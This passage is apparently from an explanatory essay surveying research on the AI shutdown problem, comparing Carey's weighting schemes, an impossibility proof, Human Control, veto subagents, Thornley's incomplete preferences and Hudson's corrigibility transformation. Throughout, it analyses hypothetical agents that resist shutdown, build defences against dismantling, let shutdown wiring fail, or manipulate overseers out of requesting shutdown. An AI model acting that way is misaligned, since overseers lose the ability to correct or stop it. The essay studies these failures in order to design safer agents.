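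In a comment on a later forum post, *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an adviser to the project partly accepts the critique. The adviser replies that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and that the CIRL researchers never thought they had solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. But the adviser agrees that confident error is a concern. For example, an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may interpret a plea for chocolate as reluctance to admit to loving vanilla.

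The post finds that CIRL agents which fall short of corrigibility mostly pause or act cautiously, and rarely go ahead with the plan that the human rejected. This is encouraging, but these agents have the right model of the game or, at worst, trust the human too much, whereas the AI with the sign error chooses the −50 outcome without pausing.

Newer work has not solved this problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that a request to shut down should make an agent think a catastrophe more likely, and that many agents would then want to stop. But an agent that mistakes the catastrophe for a success would not want to stop. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that an AI must be uncertain to leave its off-switch alone when the human is not fully rational. Carey's faulty AI was also uncertain, so uncertainty is not enough. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still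 cites Carey's point as a limit on the off-switch result.

Carey concluded in 2017 that shutdown should depend on as little as possible. A small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, should be able to override the rest of the system. Even if the system's beliefs, reward function or list of actions are wrong, it should have no incentive to remove the module and some small incentive to keep it.

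### A floor under the shutdown weight

The lower bound in the 2018 post is a modest step in that direction. It gives "pressed" some minimum weight however low the agent's estimate falls, so the agent may learn that a press is certain but never that it is impossible.

Carey describes the effect as a slight additive overestimate of the chance of a press. One reconstruction that fits this description gives "pressed" a weight of 0.1 + 0.9p after each kind of human behaviour, where p is the agent's own probability of a press and 0.1 is an illustrative floor. The table shows the most the agent would give up in each situation, assuming both goals are linear in resources.

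| Purchase | Real worth | Equal weights | Probability weights | Floor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon that pays 1 if the button stays up, with a finger on it | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Defence that saves 100 units after a jam, with a finger on the button | 1 | 50 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Shutdown link worth 1 after a press; real chance 0.5, agent's estimate 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| Coupon that pays 1 after a press, when no press is coming | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

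The lower bound deals with the overconfident agent, which keeps the link as long as doing so loses it less than about 0.1 in utility. Carey thought the problem with backstops was fixed, "as far as I can tell". That seems right for defences built in advance, at least when building them would lose the agent a lot of utility. The lower bound makes no difference after a jam, because the agent still gains by defending itself.

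Bad bets return in a milder form. An agent that knows nobody will press the button will still pay up to 0.1 for a coupon that pays out only if the button is pressed, so someone could repeatedly sell it such coupons at 0.09.

The floor also corrects only one kind of error. It multiplies the value the agent's model assigns to a proper shutdown, and that value can be wrong too. If the agent believes it would shut down just as well with the link cut, it places no value on the link, whatever the weight. By the 2017 paper's standard, much of the system still has to work correctly.

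### Bad bets or overconfidence

Carey suspected that no choice of weights could avoid both failures. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The agent's score adds up its results in several imagined cases, each multiplied by a weight.
2. If the agent is always to care about a press, the weight on "pressed" must stay above some minimum whatever the agent believes.
3. Sometimes the real chance of a press is below that minimum, and the agent knows it.
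4. The agent then overpays for anything that is useful only after a press.
5. Without a minimum, the weight can fall to almost nothing when the agent is wrong about the press, and the agent neglects the button.

Carey suggested this but did not prove it. It applies to scores that are weighted sums over cases, and perhaps to other kinds. The difficulty is that an agent that is rightly sure and one that is wrongly sure have the same estimate, so any rule based on the estimate treats them alike.

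How much this matters depends on the prices. In the reconstruction above, a floor of size δ protects any link that costs less than δ times its value, and the agent overpays by at most δ for a coupon worth 1. The link in the example costs 1% of its value, so a floor of 0.02 would save it. If shutdown equipment is cheap to maintain, the agent can be quite safe from overconfidence while making only rather small bad bets.

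Premise 4 doesn't hold if the agent already has all the resources it needs to shut down. Carey's hopes for the scheme rested largely on the agent having these resources and not optimising too hard. Those hopes are weaker in a volatile world with many other dangers. Suppose building a shelter for the shutdown system reduces utility by 8 units but would prevent a loss of 100 under U_S. With a floor of 0.1, the agent values the shelter at 10 or more, so it builds the shelter even if nobody will ever press the button.

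Carey advised using the probabilities if the second goal is resource-hungry, like manufacturing tables, and using the floor if it is critical, as shutdown is, accepting the bad bets that follow. Carey's later work with Tom Everitt, *Human Control* (2023), went back to equal weights on the two interventions.

The post also considers an alternative to adding up weighted cases. The agent evaluates each policy under several probability distributions, such as its own and one that treats the button states as equally likely, and picks the policy whose lowest score is highest. The idea is to treat the true distribution as unknowable and prepare for any of these.

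This doesn't get rid of bad bets. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.001 to a button press, and one policy scores 10 under U_N and 2 under U_S. Its lowest expected score is 6, under the even distribution. A second policy scores 8 and 4.1, so its lowest expected score is 6.05. The agent prefers the second policy, giving up 2 points if there is no press, which it considers almost certain, to gain 2.1 points if there is one. Carey objected to this kind of trade, in which the agent sacrifices one goal for a slight gain on whichever goal is doing worse.

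Overconfidence can also return. If a normal run scores 10 and a shutdown scores about 20, the lowest result comes from the agent's own distribution, which gives a button press a probability of 0.001, so the agent drops the shutdown link again. Which failure appears depends on how the designers happened to scale the two goals.

Neth's paper suggests a further difficulty. Agents that give special attention to the worst case, or that work with a set of probabilities instead of one, sometimes prefer not to receive free information. An agent that fixes its whole plan at the start can avoid this by planning to ignore whatever doesn't help. But an agent that reconsiders after every observation might decide not to look at its shutdown button.

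## Later theorems and designs

Carey suspected that an agent can avoid overconfidence only by making some bad bets. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a later forum post, proves that an agent indifferent to its button must also make some bad bets, whatever form its objective takes.

### Indifference and sane bets

The proof concerns two conditions on an agent with a utility function U. Applied to a shutdown button, they are:

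- Sane pure bets: if actions A and B make a press equally likely, and E[U | A] > E[U | B], the agent prefers A.
- Weak indifference: if E[U | A, pressed] > E[U | B, pressed] and E[U | A, unpressed] > E[U | B, unpressed], the agent prefers A.

Sane pure bets requires the agent to bet sensibly only when the bet doesn't affect the button. Weak indifference stops the agent from accepting a loss to change the odds of a press, since the loss would lower its expected utility whether or not the button is pressed.

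The post's example is a war between two countries, which a commenter restates in terms of shutdown. In this version, the agent can behave alarmingly, which makes the chance that the shutdown button is pressed 90%, or reassuringly, which makes it 10%. The agent must also bet on whether the button will be pressed, and betting on the likelier outcome carries a penalty of 0.1.

| Behaviour and bet | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
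|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming, bets on no press | 1 | 0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Alarming, bets on a press | −0.1 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.8 |
| Reassuring, bets on a press | 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Reassuring, bets on no press | 0.9 | −0.1 | 10% | 0.8 |

Sane pure bets and weak indifference together make the agent's preferences circular. Sane pure bets implies that an alarming agent should bet on a press. Weak indifference implies that an agent betting on a press should be reassuring, because that gives 0.1 more utility whether or not the button is pressed. But sane pure bets also implies that a reassuring agent should bet on no press, and weak indifference implies that an agent betting on no press should be alarming, again for 0.1 more utility either way. The post shows how to build such a case for any utility function that ranks at least one outcome above another.

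Any objective that puts fixed positive weights on the two button states satisfies weak indifference, so it must lead to the wrong choice in at least one of these bets. If w is the weight on "pressed", the alarming agent bets correctly only when w is above 0.55, and the reassuring agent only when w is below 0.45. With equal weights, both agents bet wrongly. Carey's probability weights gave the coupon the correct value because the finger was already on the button. They fail here because the agent bets before anyone reaches for the button, and its own behaviour changes the odds of a press.

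The proof therefore confirms part of Carey's suspicion and extends it to every agent without circular preferences, not just those that add up weighted cases. It leaves open whether avoiding overconfidence requires bad bets, because it doesn't cover mistaken beliefs. Weak indifference doesn't prevent an agent from neglecting the button, since an agent with Armstrong's utility indifference satisfies it and still plans as if nobody will ever press the button.

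It's also debatable whether a corrigible agent should always make sane pure bets. The same comment gives the example of an AI tasked with raising human intelligence. It could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that makes people smarter and also makes them love the AI. Nobody would press the button in either case, so an agent that makes sane pure bets would prefer the virus if it works faster. The condition depends only on the probabilities of a press, not on how the agent brought them about.

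The post concludes that designers should look for agents that break one of the conditions in limited ways, with a known bound on the harm. Carey's floor is a partial example because it limits how much the agent overpays for a coupon once the finger's position is known, but not how badly it bets on presses that its own behaviour causes.

### The overseer who doesn't ask

Even an agent that obeys every press is unsafe if the overseer never learns that a press is needed. *Human Control* builds this into its definition of a controllable agent. Its model follows the same steps as the button problem of Soares and colleagues, but adds the human's own utility from the result, with 0 as neutral. Carey and Everitt call the agent's policy shutdown instructable if it has three properties:

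- Obedience: under do(shutdown requested), the agent and any subagents are certain to shut down.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent continue is worth less than shutting it down.
- Caution: if the agent shut down, the human's expected utility would be at least 0.

Caution prevents an agent from making itself so indispensable that even a well-informed human would never dare switch it off. Carey and Everitt prove that any policy with all three properties gives the human an expected utility of at least 0.

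They then compare utility indifference with causal indifference, their name for the counterfactual objective. Their result for utility indifference (Proposition 16) makes the strong assumptions that the agent can still obey after any first action it might favour, and that every available policy is already cautious. Even then, the agent is sure to obey only in situations that its policy actually leads to. The builder in the earlier example violates the first assumption, because it can no longer shut everything down after making machinery that ignores the button.

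For causal indifference, it is enough that at least one obedient policy exists (Proposition 17). The shutdown goal penalises any failure to shut down. If the penalty is large enough, the agent chooses an obedient policy from the start, so it builds machinery that responds to the button. This formalises the equal-weight score's advantage in the earlier table.

Both propositions also assume that indifference leaves the human vigilant, which Carey and Everitt's Example 25 shows can be false. In the example, a human is equally likely to want the agent shut down or running, and honestly says which unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation brings the agent a small gain unrelated to the button, but may cause the human not to request a shutdown they would have wanted, in which case the human's utility is −4. Both kinds of agent manipulate the human and then obey whatever request follows. The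 human's expected utility is −1/4, so they would have been better off with the agent shut down.

This is a fourth kind of failure, separate from betting on the button, resisting a backstop and misjudging the chance of a press. Carey's repairs don't help, because manipulation raises the agent's score if the button isn't pressed and doesn't lower it if the button is pressed. No choice of weights can make manipulation unattractive, and setting a minimum shutdown weight only reduces how much the gain counts.

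Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution as hard constraints. It works by definition if some policy meets all three. But they concede that checking vigilance and caution directly requires the human's true utility function, and designers who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the overseer.

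### Two subagents with vetoes

In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed replacing the weighted sum with a negotiation between two subagents. One maximises E[U_N | do(unpressed)] and the other maximises E[U_S | do(pressed)]. If they don't agree on an action, the AI takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

Each subagent is certain that the button will end up in the state that puts it in charge, so it agrees to give up control in the other state. Once the button's state is known, the matching subagent takes over. Before then, either subagent can veto a plan that is worse for it than the default, so the shutdown subagent can block the creation of machines that would ignore the button. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that neither subagent has a reason to influence the button, but they were least confident of this claim because bets with outside agents might create one.

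They also listed several limits. The AI doesn't try to keep the button working or the operators alive. If doing nothing is already ideal under U_S, the shutdown subagent will veto any other action. The designers have to divide bargaining power between the subagents and stop either one from escaping the arrangement.

Taylor pointed out in a comment that the AI still makes bad bets because it treats the button as independent of the human who presses it. Someone replied that a third subagent with ordinary beliefs could profit from the others' mistakes, thereby correcting the AI's odds, but left open whether this would bring back a motive to influence the button. The impossibility proof suggests that it would, because if the third subagent made every pure bet sensible, the AI as a whole would have to give up weak indifference or have circular preferences.

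The design also does poorly on the backstop test. In the earlier example, a defence against dismantling costs 10 units and saves 100. If the operators are sure to push the button, the normal-goal subagent expects a jam and gains 90 units from the defence. The shutdown subagent may object to the expense, but its veto only guarantees it the default outcome. After a real jam, the agreement gives the normal-goal subagent full control, and nothing in the design then opposes resistance.

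The design handles overconfidence better. The shutdown subagent is built to be certain that the button will be pressed, so misleading evidence that nobody will press it can't reduce the subagent's influence. The subagent would also willingly spend resources to maintain the wire between the button and the controls.

This becomes more complicated when the button can be pressed in more than one round. One commenter described a deal to build a successor that serves U_N forever if nobody presses the button in the first round. The shutdown subagent accepts because it is certain that someone will press the button in that round. If nobody does, later presses have no effect. Wentworth and Lorell's extension to many rounds has a separate subagent for each time the button could be pressed, and those expecting a later press should veto the deal. But another commenter worried that a subagent expecting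 an early shutdown would also veto any use of resources that only brings benefits later.

### Ignoring how long a run lasts

A different approach is to question whether the agent needs to compare being shut down with carrying on at all. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems showing that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains that, under the first theorem, an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects after no press to what it expects after one.

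Thornley's 2025 proposal avoids this by giving the agent incomplete preferences. The agent has preferences between possible runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad they are. When it must choose directly between a short run and a long one, it chooses at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applies a training method for this to reinforcement-learning agents and language models, lowering the reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length.

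Real choices usually leave several run lengths possible. In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown, in which case it makes one paperclip and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. Or it can resist, which leaves no time for the first paperclip but raises the chance of survival to 90%. Resisting yields more paperclips on average (1.8 against 1.2), but Thornley's agent compares the options one length at a time. In a short run, allowing shutdown yields one paperclip and resisting yields none. In a long run, they yield three and two. Allowing shutdown is better at both lengths, so the agent allows it. In general, the agent never gains by shifting probability between lengths.

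Thornley acknowledges cases where this reasoning doesn't apply. An agent might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. It might also take survival after resisting as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect ten paperclips from a long run in which it resisted. Resisting then looks better if the run is long, so the comparison no longer settles whether the agent will resist. This resembles the lottery objection, since the agent again evaluates an action by what a favourable result would imply. Thornley expects such cases to matter little in practice, partly because surviving after resisting feebly would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting.

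When comparing options at one length doesn't settle the choice for every length, Thornley wants the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. The agent can then still make bad bets. For example, if it gives equal weight to ending at the next step and to continuing, it will again pay up to 0.5 for Carey's coupon, despite the finger on the button. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, similarly objects that very unlikely events can dominate the agent's choices, which may badly reduce its performance or make it incorrigible.

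This design is, however, the best of the three at handling backstops. Dismantling the agent ends a run just as the button does, so the agent has no reason to spend resources on a defence that only helps it survive, even after a jam. Carey's floor didn't achieve this. The protection covers only backstops that end the run. If operators respond to a jam by freezing the agent's bank account, the run continues with fewer resources, and the agent has an ordinary reason to prevent the freeze.

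The agent also doesn't resist shutdown when it is wrongly confident that nobody will press the button, as long as it gives every run length some probability. But it neglects its shutdown equipment even when its beliefs are correct. Maintaining the wire from the button lowers its utility by 0.01 at every run length and otherwise only makes an early end more likely, so the agent lets the wire fail. Soares and colleagues wanted the agent to have a duty to repair safety measures, but Thornley's statement of the shutdown problem doesn't include one. Thornley recommends several independent ways to shut the agent down, which would help against a badly placed factory, but the agent has no reason to maintain any of them if upkeep lowers its utility.

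### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation takes an existing goal and turns it into one that accepts changes, including shutdown, which Hudson treats as a change to the goal of shutting down at once. The agent gets the option to refuse any such update at no cost, and makes this choice along with each action. Its reward for an action is then the value the original goal would have predicted if the agent had refused updates, whether or not it actually refuses them. Accepting updates earns a small bonus, δ. In symbols, the reward is

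Q(s, a, refuse) + δ × [1 if the agent accepts, otherwise 0],

where Q is the predicted long-run value of action a in situation s under the original goal. The agent cares only about this immediate reward, so it has no future reward to protect.

Suppose a task has a utility of 10, unplugging the off-switch first reduces utility by 1, δ is 0.1, and a human will stop the task if they can.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
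|---|---|---|
| Do the task, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept updates | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

Because the agent can refuse an update without penalty, unplugging the switch would be wasted effort, and the bonus then makes accepting better than refusing. Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include avoiding updates for its own sake, with no loss of performance while nobody requests an update. An extension covers new agents that the first agent creates, but designers must be able to identify the actions that would create incorrigible ones.

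Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent had to cross tiles that might shut it down, which represented either legitimate or illegitimate commands. With the transformation, the agent usually disabled only the illegitimate tile. Agents trained with the alternative methods almost never did this. In the second, a fruit-picking agent received a legitimate update to stop picking unripe fruit. The transformed agent stayed closest to the intended behaviour, though a large reward for being updated also worked well.

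Hudson admits that an agent might do permanent damage before an update arrives, and that the method has yet to work on large language models. The method provides only one of Carey and Everitt's three properties, obedience. The other two, vigilance and caution, depend on the choice of the original goal. The transformation also discourages interference with updates only when interfering has some downside for the agent.

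That last condition affects how the agent behaves in Carey's tests. The agent evaluates its actions as if it will refuse every update, so it sees no value in the wire from the button and will neglect it to save 0.01, just as a utility-indifferent agent would. How the agent values a bet depends on the bet's exact wording. It prices a coupon on the button's position correctly, since people can still press a button that the agent ignores. But it will pay almost 1 for a coupon that pays only if it isn't shut down, however likely a shutdown is.

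False beliefs about the chance of a button press don't affect whether the agent accepts an update that reaches it. As Hudson notes, the same prediction enters the reward for accepting and for refusing, so any error cancels and the bonus determines the agent's choice. This protects against overconfidence better than Carey's floor, which still depends on the agent's estimate of a shutdown's value. However, if a programmer gave the bonus the wrong sign, the agent would refuse the update.

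The transformation protects only the channels that its designers define as legitimate. If the off-switch fails and operators start to dismantle the machine by some other route, the agent predicts the loss and will give up 10 units to avoid losing 100. Designers could count dismantling as a legitimate update, but they would then have to let the agent refuse it without losing anything, which would make it a weak backstop.
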